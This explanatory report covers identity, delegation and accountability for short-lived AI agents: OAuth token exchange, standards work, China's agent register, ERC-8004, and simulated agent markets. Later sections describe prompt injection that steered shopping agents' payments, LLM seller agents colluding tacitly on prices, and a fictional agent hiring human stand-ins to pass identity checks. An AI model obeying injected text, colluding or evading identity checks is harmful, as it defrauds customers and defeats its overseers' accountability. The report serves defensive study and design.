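The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires, here 09:08. The first "sub" names the manager. The outermost "act" entry names the current actor, the customs sub-agent, and each entry nested inside it names the agent that acted before it. The innermost entry names the orchestrator, which acted first.

Under RFC 8693, the customs service must decide whether to accept the token using only the outer fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". Suppose the haulier had blocked transport-subagent-2 after a previous mistake. The customs service would still have to accept an otherwise valid token that lists it as an earlier actor. The booking service was the place to stop the sub-agent, because it was the current actor there.

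Another token field, "may_act", specifies in advance who may become the actor. It suits temporary agents poorly because the manager's token exists before the sub-agents do, so the field would have to specify a kind of agent instead of an instance.

The record is also only as reliable as the last server that signed it. The haulier's server signs the fourth token as a whole, so a reader has to trust that it copied the repair firm's entries correctly. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating such a chain. It proposes six formats, some showing the full chain and others only part of it. The haulier might prefer a partial format, since the full record would show a customer how the haulier organises its work. *OAuth Actor Profile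 for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that OAuth has no consistent way to record actors across different kinds of token, so a chain could become unreadable when one kind replaces another.

### When authority widens

Applied to the scopes of the four tokens, S₁ to S₄, the rule that permissions should never grow at a hand-over gives

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃ ⊇ S₄.

The pump delivery breaks this rule at the third token. The manager had no permission to use the haulier's customs service, so "file-declaration" cannot have come from the manager's token. The haulier added it. This can be legitimate, since customers hire a haulier partly to do things they can't. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record Justin Richer's observation at a July meeting that narrowing authority at a boundary often involves "an expansion of rights within a limited scope".

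The repair firm and the haulier therefore have to agree on whether "book-transport" includes making customs declarations in the firm's name. RFC 8693 does not settle this, because each service defines its own scopes and the authorisation server decides what to issue. It also does not require a new token to carry less authority than the old one.

A token can also grant more access than anyone intended. If it covers several scopes and several services, it grants every combination of them. For example, a sub-agent that requested "book-slot" and "book-transport" for both the building site and the haulier would receive four rights, two of which it doesn't need. A separate token for each service avoids this.

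### How long a copied token works

Suppose the repair firm issues tokens for ten minutes and the purchasing sub-agent finishes its work after three. If someone has copied its token, the copy can still place orders for

10 − 3 = 7 minutes.

Because the sub-agent started in minute 1, its token expires in minute 11. All six agents are gone by minute 9, so none exists during the token's last two minutes of validity.

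The copy works because this is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. The supplier's system can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued the token, so it can't detect that the sub-agent has ended. It could instead check with the issuer before each order that the token is still valid. That would block the copy only if the platform notified the issuer when the sub-agent ended, and orders would stop whenever the issuer was unavailable. The firm could also tie the token to a secret key that the sub-agent must prove it holds. A copied token would then be useless by itself, although a thief with access to the agent's memory might copy the key too.

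Shorter token lifetimes need less co-operation from the supplier. The examples in RFC 8693 include a token that lasts one minute and another that lasts an hour. With one-minute tokens, the copied token could outlive the sub-agent by at most a minute, but the sub-agent would need at least three tokens to do its work.

Cancelling a whole chain is harder. If the manager calls off the delivery in minute 5 and the firm revokes the orchestrator's token, the tokens derived from it may still work. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. A company can build a system that passes revocations along, but the standard does not require one. At the July meeting, Pamela Dingle said that revoking a session is harder than starting one, "especially if the agent is no longer available".

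A chain can also outlast the time limit on its first token. RFC 8693 allows the expiry of the old token to influence that of the new one, but it doesn't impose a maximum. If each of the three exchanges happened just before the previous token expired, authority that the firm had granted for ten minutes would last for almost

4 × 10 = 40 minutes.

An authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the old one. It should also be careful with refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access after its original credential has expired. Under the specification, servers will typically not issue refresh tokens when exchanging one temporary credential for another, but they may do so when the user is absent, which is nearly always the case for an agent working alone.

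### What a valid token does not prove

Even if all of these checks worked perfectly, the haulier could still file the false customs form. Bu (2026) warns in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* that a single token can seem to establish more authority or accountability than its recipient can verify. User authority, the identity of an instance and evidence of an action are separate claims, and different parties have to check them.

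The name "customs-subagent-5" identifies a single instance only if the haulier never gives two instances the same name. If the haulier numbers its sub-agents from 1 each morning, the name will refer to a different instance every day. Even a unique name shows only that the customs service received that instance's token, and someone else may have presented a copy.

The token shows that the chain began with a credential naming the manager and that the haulier's server allowed the filing. It does not show who authorised the filing, or that the manager knew about the form. A confused deputy can produce an equally tidy record, as happened with the €200 unloading fee.

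The token is least useful for checking whether the form matched the manager's intention. The scope "file-declaration" permits both true and false declarations, and none of the four tokens contains the manager's sentence about a new pump. Dick Hardt has proposed attaching a "mission" to a group of requests, so that each service could see the goal they serve. When he described the idea at the July meeting, Ted Hardie replied that designers should keep tokens that link a request to a mission separate from tokens that authorise an action. Even with the mission attached, someone would have to compare it with the form and notice the mismatch between a new pump and a returning one.

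Flanagan notes that a service often needs to know only that an agent may perform an action, not who gave it the authority. But if the action later turns out to be wrong, an investigator will need to know who authorized the agent, so someone must have kept a record.

### Records that outlast the agents

Two American industry coalitions told NIST that companies must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when agents fail, as Kotz reports. They asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what an agent did. For temporary agents, this means recording each step when it happens:

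| Event | What to record | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts | a unique ID, the model and program version, the agent or person that started it, the time | the platform that runs it |
| A server exchanges a token | the IDs of the old and new tokens, the subject, actor, audience, scope and expiry | the authorisation server |
| An agent hands over work | the exact message and any files with it | both agents' platforms |
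| An agent acts | the token's ID, the request, the data sent and the reply | the service that receives the request |
| A token or an agent ends | the time and the reason | the authorisation server and the platform |

The second row is easy to overlook. The exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so the authorisation server may be the only place that shows one led to the other. If the server records the pair, an investigator can start with the customs form, find the fourth token in the customs service's log and follow the exchanges back to the manager, moving from the haulier's records to the repair firm's halfway along.

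The third row would explain the error. The investigator could use tokens and their IDs to find the right agents, but only the messages would show where "pump for repair job" became "repair pump". The logs should contain token IDs, not the tokens themselves, because anyone who could read an unexpired token in a log could use it.

An agent's name also has to identify it after a move. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes an agent whose name is its web address. When its owner switches cloud providers, the address changes, and someone reading an old log can't be sure whether the two names refer to the same agent. Rodriguez proposes names that contain the responsible organisation, the agent's function and a unique ID, but not its location. A simulation with 10,000 registered agents tested whether searches for these names returned the right results, but this is weaker evidence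 than use by real companies.

A unique name for the sub-agent would not establish who is responsible for it years later. At the July meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah objected that engineers were planning audit records while leaving identity to systems that issue only temporary credentials. In Ihsanullah's view, an audit is worth building only if someone can find out who was responsible after the sessions have ended and the credentials have expired. A log therefore needs to name a lasting owner as well as the agent. In the pump delivery, the two companies could be the lasting owners if the record names them and both still exist.

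Full records reduce privacy. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A complete delegation chain could reveal those details to every company in it. RFC 8693 recommends including as little personal data as necessary and allows a pseudonym for the user. The repair firm could therefore replace the manager's address with a code and keep the key in its own records. The haulier could still trace the request to the firm, and the firm could identify the manager if a customs officer asked.

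### Standards and drafts at the IETF

The IETF publishes its standards as documents called RFCs, but most of its work on agents consists of Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. An individual draft has no formal standing. A working group that adopts one takes responsibility for it but may still change or abandon the text. In April 2026, Teodor's *Problem Statement* (2026) counted more than thirty individual drafts on agent protocols filed in 2025 and 2026.

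RFC 8693 is much more mature. Its text has been stable since January 2020, and when it appeared, its co-author Mike Jones wrote that Box, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and others already used the approach in production. But those were mostly conventional services, so their experience is little evidence of how well the approach would work for chains of agents that last a few minutes.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how to apply workload identity and OAuth to agents without inventing a new protocol. It was an individual draft in July. Its model, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), has since moved into WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan also found two unrelated proposals, both named AAuth. Hardt's now contributes to work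 at the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. The other, from Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth.

| Document | What it offers | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues | token exchange and the nested record of actors | published standard |
| AIMS | a guide to combining existing standards for agents | working-group draft |
| Campbell | access for new agents without registering each one | individual draft |
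| Prasad and colleagues | delegation chains that others can verify | individual draft from June, valid until 17 December |
| McGuinness | one way to record actors across token types | individual draft from April, valid until 1 November |
| Bu | rules on which claims a recipient can verify | individual draft from August, valid until February 2027 |

Token exchange is ready to use, but the additions that would make it trustworthy across several companies are still proposals. The group responsible for OAuth spent part of the autumn discussing whether its old assumptions still hold for agents. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it.

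The IETF has found it hard to decide what else it should do. On 18 March 2026 it held a session in Shenzhen called CATALIST to survey the competing efforts. The organisers never intended the session to form a working group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026). The programme included six proposals, and participants voted 100 to 43 for the IETF to continue coordinating work on agents. The IETF's minutes, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (2026), also record a complaint that security had disappeared from the agenda. About 100 people joined a separate meeting on agent security the next day, according to its organisers' *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*.

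The July meeting in Vienna, called agentproto, was meant to form a group. Participants supported the idea by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38, and the chairs sent the scope back for revision. While 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. These votes were not binding. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until someone had demonstrated that agents could pass such complicated authorisation data around safely. A co-chair compiled the draft minutes with Claude Code and asked readers to check the speakers' names, so the vote counts are more certain than who said what.

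The IETF's San Francisco meeting in November included a session on tracing delegation between agents. The drafts in this area overlap less than their number suggests. Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) compared the IETF's work with the W3C's and found that the two bodies mostly address different problems.

### The OpenID Foundation and NIST

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) helped define the problem before most of these drafts appeared. The OpenID Foundation published it in October 2025 as a white paper on the main challenges where AI meets digital identity. The foundation built on it in a March 2026 response to the US government, where it described the white paper as a "call to action" and warned that people expect finer control over agents than deployed identity systems can provide (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on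 AI agent security*, 2026). The white paper has influenced the debate, but it contains no protocol that a company could adopt.

NIST is working on more practical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing standards to agents, using commercial products. They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with its task, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that NIST also treats chains in which one agent starts another as an open question. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

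NIST has since begun to publish its thinking in a series of blog posts. The August post covered existing weaknesses, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October. According to *Who Is That Agent?* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation planned meetings in April with the healthcare, finance and education sectors about what prevents them from adopting AI. These preparations are useful, but they bind no one, and the government has not yet solved the problem for itself. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

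The proposed project is also too narrow for the pump delivery. Hogan Lovells reports that it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may include them. It could help the repair firm manage its own four agents, but it would cover the haulier's two only if the firm already trusted the haulier. It would not help the firm deal with a haulier it didn't know.

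## Registers that tie agents to people: China's national scheme and ERC-8004

A repair firm that hires a haulier it has never dealt with needs assurance that somebody will answer for the haulier's agent. Sign-in systems for partners who already trust each other don't provide it, but a public register might. China has built a national register that links agents to verified people while hiding who those people are. By contrast, ERC-8004, a standard for blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), lets anyone register an agent without showing who they are. Customers' public reviews should then reveal whether the agent is reliable.

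### How the Chinese scheme links an agent to a person

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the Chinese system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They work for a company that helped develop the system and for the public bodies involved, and the first author has a commercial interest in the joint venture that runs it. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the system or check it beyond what the paper describes.

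Suppose that the haulier in the pump delivery is a self-employed driver in China. The driver opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the country's central planning agency. The application sends the driver to the Ministry of Public Security's online identity service, which checks who the driver is, partly by a face scan. The ministry then confirms to SIC that the driver is a real person and supplies a reference number, but no name. SIC will always get the same number for this driver, while any other organisation will get a different one. Each person goes through this check once. (A company goes through the business registration authority's data service instead.)

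The driver next installs SIC's connector, a tool server of the kind that the Model Context Protocol uses, on the computer where the agent runs. The agent has a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key secret. SIC registers the public key and issues a credential that links it to the driver's pseudonymous ID. The credential contains neither the driver's name nor the reference number. To add another agent later, the driver repeats only this second step.

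When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a new proof generated from the credential. The proof shows that the agent is tied to a verified person without revealing who, and the service keeps it as a record of the call. Services check every such call, so if SIC revokes an agent's credential, the agent loses access the next time it calls.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
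|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | the reference number and the driver's name | any record of the driver's agents |
| SIC | the reference number and the driver's agents | the driver's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the national domain registry | the agent's public address and key | any link to the driver |
| A service the agent calls | proof that this agent made the call | any link to the driver |

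He and colleagues call this arrangement split-knowledge binding. A thief who copied one agency's database would get either the names or the agents, but not both.

### From the false form to a name

If the customs service in the pump case had required these proofs, the officer could identify the driver's agent from the service's record. To find the driver, a judicial or law-enforcement authority would first have to compel SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to match that number to a name. Only that authority would see both SIC's record and the ministry's.

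The legal basis is clearer for the identity service than for the tracing. The ministry's service operates under measures that took effect in July 2025 and may give a person's plain identity only to specifically authorised government agencies. For tracing, He and colleagues write that each agency needs "a valid legal instrument" before it discloses anything, but they don't specify which instruments qualify or whether the police need a court's approval. No software would block an improper request, and nobody tells the driver about the trace. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs.

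The repair firm could not run the trace itself. A customer who loses money to an anonymous agent has to persuade the authorities to act, a drawback that He and colleagues accept in order to keep names away from businesses.

The trace may also end at the wrong person. Someone avoiding responsibility could pay a stand-in to pass the face scan, and He and colleagues expect a black market in stand-ins, like those that other real-name systems have produced. Since the scan happens only once, one stand-in could link any number of agents to their own identity.

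### One link for a parent and all its sub-agents

Sub-agents that use their parent's connector inherit its link to the person without being registered themselves, and they also use the parent's keys. Temporary agents probably need some rule like this. Without it, somebody would have to link each of the 160 agents a day in the earlier example. With it, the firm needs 40 links, one for each delivery's orchestrator, or a single link if one lasting agent starts all the others.

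The drawback is that every agent in such a group signs with the same key. In the pump case, the driver's booking agent and customs sub-agent would leave identical signatures, so the officer could prove that one of the two filed the form, but not which. In the tree of 156 agents described earlier, a signature would identify the tree but not the individual agent. He and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that responsibility can be traced only to the "shared-key cluster".

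This hardly affects compensation, because the same driver is responsible for both agents. But it makes the cause harder to find, because the only logs that could tell the agents apart are on the driver's own computer. Services also can't block just the faulty sub-agent, since rejecting its key would shut out its parent and siblings too.

The driver could get round this by registering the customs sub-agent separately, by hand, since a sub-agent with its own connector needs its own link. A service could also ask for a task credential that names the instance. But the link by itself shows only that the agent is tied to a verified person. It does not show what that person allowed the agent to do, and it contains nothing about the repair firm's manager, whose request began the chain.

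### Accountability without constant identification

Companies that sell identity software for agents mostly start from the rule that no agent should be anonymous. An agent that always shows who owns it is easier to judge in advance, and knowing the owner lets a platform ban them for misconduct.

He and colleagues make two arguments against identifying agents all the time. First, people who run agents would reveal their legal identity to every platform and trading partner their agents deal with, and platforms have a record of using such information to their own advantage. Second, victims of fraud or a broken contract need a dependable way to find the responsible person afterwards. Watching an agent closely does not provide this, and giving it a bad reputation does not compensate the victim.

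The second argument is persuasive about compensation, but less so about prevention. Knowing who to sue would not have stopped a false form that took one minute to file. He and colleagues agree that monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are still useful, but admit that their system weakens some of them. A platform that bans an agent cannot stop its owner from linking a new one, and customers cannot connect the new agent to the old one's record.

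The privacy people get in return is also incomplete. The system keeps names out of daily use but still produces a detailed trail of what each agent did. An agent has the same public address everywhere, so services that pool their records can follow it from one to the next. If it books appointments for a single household, its activities alone may identify its owner. SIC can connect all of a person's agents through the reference number and can cut them all off without knowing the person's name. It is supposed to do this only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but the rules on which agencies qualify and how a person can appeal remain unsettled.

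The most serious objection is that both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues state plainly that the Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. Security researchers have also argued since the 1990s that building in government access creates an attractive target for attackers, adds complexity and sets a precedent. He and colleagues have a good answer to the concern about attackers, because neither database is enough by itself. They claim only a partial answer on complexity and none on precedent.

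They compare two alternatives:

- Under a cryptographic threshold, several parties must combine their keys before anyone can see a name, which makes an improper trace impossible without enough of them. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse. It would have required rebuilding the national identity service, and the state would probably still appoint the key holders.
- In the European Union's digital identity wallet, people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. This gives the state less power, but a person can choose to reveal nothing, which leaves a victim without a route to the owner.

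He and colleagues conclude that their design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the tracing authority. That is unusually frank for people who built the system, but they decline to judge whether China meets this condition. Linking an agent to a person is at least voluntary under current law, though owners will feel more pressure to do it as more services require proof of the link.

### Is the Chinese layer operating?

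China's digital identity service for people is in use. The Ministry of Public Security's anniversary notice, *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (公安部网安局, 2026), reports that 40 million people had obtained a digital identity by July 2026 and that the service had performed 280 million authentications. These figures cover people signing in to apps and websites, not agents.

The agent layer was in internal testing when He and colleagues wrote their paper, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. That quarter has passed, and no official launch notice is easy to find. It is therefore safest to describe the system as finished but not confirmed to be in public operation.

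Several other Chinese schemes have made news since, and readers could easily take one of them for this launch:

- In June, China's standards administration released seven documents on connecting agents. They are guidance, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards. By July the organisers had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under them, as the state broadcaster reported in 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).
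- A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs an agent identity network. It began a trial in Beijing and extended it to Xiamen on 18 September, according to the local newspaper report, 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
- CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that builds on the domain name system. It was available on Alibaba Cloud's website by October, according to the trade press report, IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026).

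CNNIC also handles addresses in the system that He and colleagues describe, which makes the third scheme especially easy to confuse with theirs.

Their system does poorly on all three questions of maturity. Its architecture has been described, but important rules about revocation are missing. Nobody has published figures on its use or independently tested it. He and colleagues have promised to report how often the authorities trace an agent, and not to treat a count of zero as proof that the system deters misuse. But some of these figures are government data and may never be published.

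Compulsory rules may follow. In July, China approved a project to write a mandatory safety standard for agents that serve the public, according to the telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报 (*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, 2026). An official quoted by Xinhua said that standards for auditing agents are still to come (周, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, 2026).

### What ERC-8004 records, and who uses it

ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and reached two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It has three registers. The identity register gives each agent a number, which belongs to a digital wallet and points to a file describing the agent and where to reach it. The reputation register stores scores from customers. The validation register is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May.

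Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the first two registers up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid description file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| With a valid file and at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
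| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The first and third rows imply that roughly 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents, about 7%, offered a service that anyone could try to contact. The number that worked may be lower, because the paper calls these addresses "live" in one place and only "declared" in another. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182. A second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, reached a similar result, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow" early adoption. Use may have grown since May, but registration counts would not reliably show it.

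The reputation register is also unreliable. Customers can attach any label to a score, so one agent's 95 may refer to uptime and another's to successful jobs. A single extreme score can shift an agent's average. Few reviews come with evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent, although the standard lets reviewers attach proof of payment. An agent's owner cannot review it from the wallet that owns it but can open another wallet to do so. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the register cannot serve as a signal of trust in its current form, and they propose changes for the standard's next revision.

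ERC-8004 is ahead of the Chinese agent layer in one respect, because independent researchers could examine every entry, but their findings count against relying on it.

### Reputation when a new identity is cheap

Creating many false identities to gain influence or escape punishment is known as a Sybil attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that the classic reputation systems for open networks assume fairly stable identities. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a new identity costs *c*, and that its owner needs *n* fake reviews at a price of *f* each to look as trustworthy as before. Someone who gains *g* by cheating comes out ahead if

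*g* > *c* + *nf*.

Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. Paying that a hundred times would come to $0.27 on Base or $5.50 on Ethereum, plus the cost of registering. The doubtful €200 unloading fee in the earlier example would cover either total many times over.

Raising *f* is the easier fix, for example by counting only reviews with proof of payment, though an owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet. Customers could also distrust every newcomer, but that would penalise honest temporary agents most, because an agent that exists for four minutes has no time to build a record.

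It makes more sense to attach the reputation to something that lasts. The haulier could register its booking service once and let instances come and go behind that entry, much as they do behind an Agent2Agent card. Customers would then rate the service as a whole, but the entry would not show which instance did the work or whether the haulier had changed the model since the last review. An ERC-8004 identity is also transferable, so the haulier could sell it to a stranger with its good reviews attached.

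China's face scan makes it hard to register as a second person, but not to link a second agent. In principle, the ministry's reference numbers could help, because each organisation gets its own stable number for the same person. A marketplace with access to these numbers could recognise a driver it had banned without learning the driver's name. It could also connect all of that driver's agents, as SIC can now.

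ERC-8004 ties an agent only to a wallet, whose owner may have died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a design fiction about agents that keep trading on a blockchain after their owners die, because the software runs for as long as the wallet has funds. In it, an agent gets round a rule that every agent must have a verified human owner by hiring people to pass the identity checks. The story is not evidence that this has happened, but He and colleagues expect human stand-ins to create the same weakness.

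## Agents with different owners: a simulated market and Moltbook

A register can show a repair firm who answers for a haulier's agent, but not how that agent will behave with other agents. Each owner can test its own agent first, but agents that pass separate tests can still fail together. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents have different owners, there are failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach". The evidence on such failures comes mainly from simulated markets and from Moltbook, a public website for agents.

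### A market staffed by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft Research, in which agents do all the buying and selling. Customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, and could search, send messages and pay. Each business had an agent that could reply and make offers. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

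Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacked any of these was worthless to the customer. The researchers calculated the customer's gain as

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The value is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12 for the customer, but one that pays $10 at a restaurant without music loses $10. The agent does not know at first which restaurants have music, so it has to ask.

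When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. When the agents had to write their own search queries, most commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right items. But a longer list of results made their choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from three search results to 100 reduced the total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

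The researchers then let some businesses cheat, comparing an honest description with five manipulative ones. These used false awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection (text written to look like instructions to the agent). The stronger injection was a fake emergency alert saying that a rival restaurant had closed after an E. coli outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection.

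Every model also tended to choose the first offer it received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and third offers rarely won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the ratio was only 4.5 in the least biased result, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

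A test of a single agent could reveal this bias if the tester looked for it, but its main effect is on the market. An owner whose agent takes the first acceptable offer may pay a little too much, but if nearly all agents do this, businesses gain more from replying quickly than from improving their prices or their work. The repair firm's transport sub-agent, for example, might write to three hauliers and book the one whose agent answered in two seconds. The firm could prevent this by having its software hold back all offers until a deadline, and a marketplace could do the same for everyone.

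The models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market was also static, so no agent learned from earlier deals and no business gained or lost repeat customers. Most real markets don't work this way, but temporary agents that met once and kept no records would face similar conditions.

### How prices rise without an agreement

Sellers' agents that meet repeatedly can cause a different problem, even if they all follow their instructions. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four agents sell similar products for 200 rounds. Each was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination.

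Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. When all four firms charged 1.33, none could gain by changing its own price alone, so Lee used this as the competitive price. Each firm then earned about 0.08 per round. If the four had acted as one monopoly, they would have charged 2.05 and earned 0.20 each.

Suppose all four charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50. It attracts customers from the others, and its profit for that round rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others respond by going back to the competitive price, every seller earns 0.08 from then on. The seller that cut its price gains 0.14 once but loses 0.12 in every later round, so after two of those rounds it is worse off than if it had stayed at 2.05. Every seller can work this out from the prices it sees, so each has a reason to keep its price high. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute because competition law generally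 requires an agreement.

Lee measured how much of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. The results below are averages over the last 50 rounds, with 20 runs of each market.

| Sellers in the market | Share of extra monopoly profit captured | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
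| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT agents | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude agents | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One agent of each kind | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT agents' prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which left both sides worse off than under a monopoly. Their negative result is therefore not a sign of hard competition. The simulation used the cheapest models available from all four providers, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results are weak evidence of how the same companies' best models would behave.

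Tests of each model on its own would have predicted the mixed markets badly. Their averages were 76% for Gemini with Claude and 40% for all four models, but the actual results were 92% and 2%. However, none of the differences for particular mixtures remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Mixed markets as a group were not clearly less collusive than the others, so a regulator could not rely on a variety of models to keep prices down.

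The agents' behaviour also differed from the textbook account. Every Claude agent opened at 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00. They lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds, then barely changed them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude agents cut their own price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini agents 22%. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the agents started high and stopped cutting too soon, and fear of retaliation may have mattered less. Better models might lower prices by discovering that they can safely undercut such rivals, or they might keep prices high by learning to retaliate.

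Responsibility for the result is also hard to assign. Gemini agents did the most to raise prices, but the Claude or DeepSeek agents in the same market charged slightly less and earned more. A penalty for whoever raised the price would miss the firms that gained most.

The evidence is mixed on whether owners can prevent collusion by telling their agents not to collude. Lee reports that in experiments on governing collusion, like those described in *Institutional AI* (2026), a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

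### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook seemed to show what agents would do outside a laboratory. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where agents could post and people could only read. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots of their posts spread around the world.

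In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate what the agents did by themselves from what people prompted them to do. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes its timing irregular. Li therefore measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours give a ratio well above 1.

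Li counted agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and the rest were unclear. These percentages cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of almost 56,000 in the data. Li also traced six widely reported themes to their first posts, none of which came from an agent that clearly posted on a regular schedule.

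The main check on this method came from a security breach that took the site offline for about 44 hours around 1 February. Agents needed new credentials to return. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people first reconnected the agents they were actively using, while agents on a schedule had to wait for their owners to notice. But Li also attributes a surge of regular posting over the next three days to scheduled agents not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation. Timing also had no significant association with promotional content or with the owners' profiles, so the 15.3% is best treated as a rough estimate.

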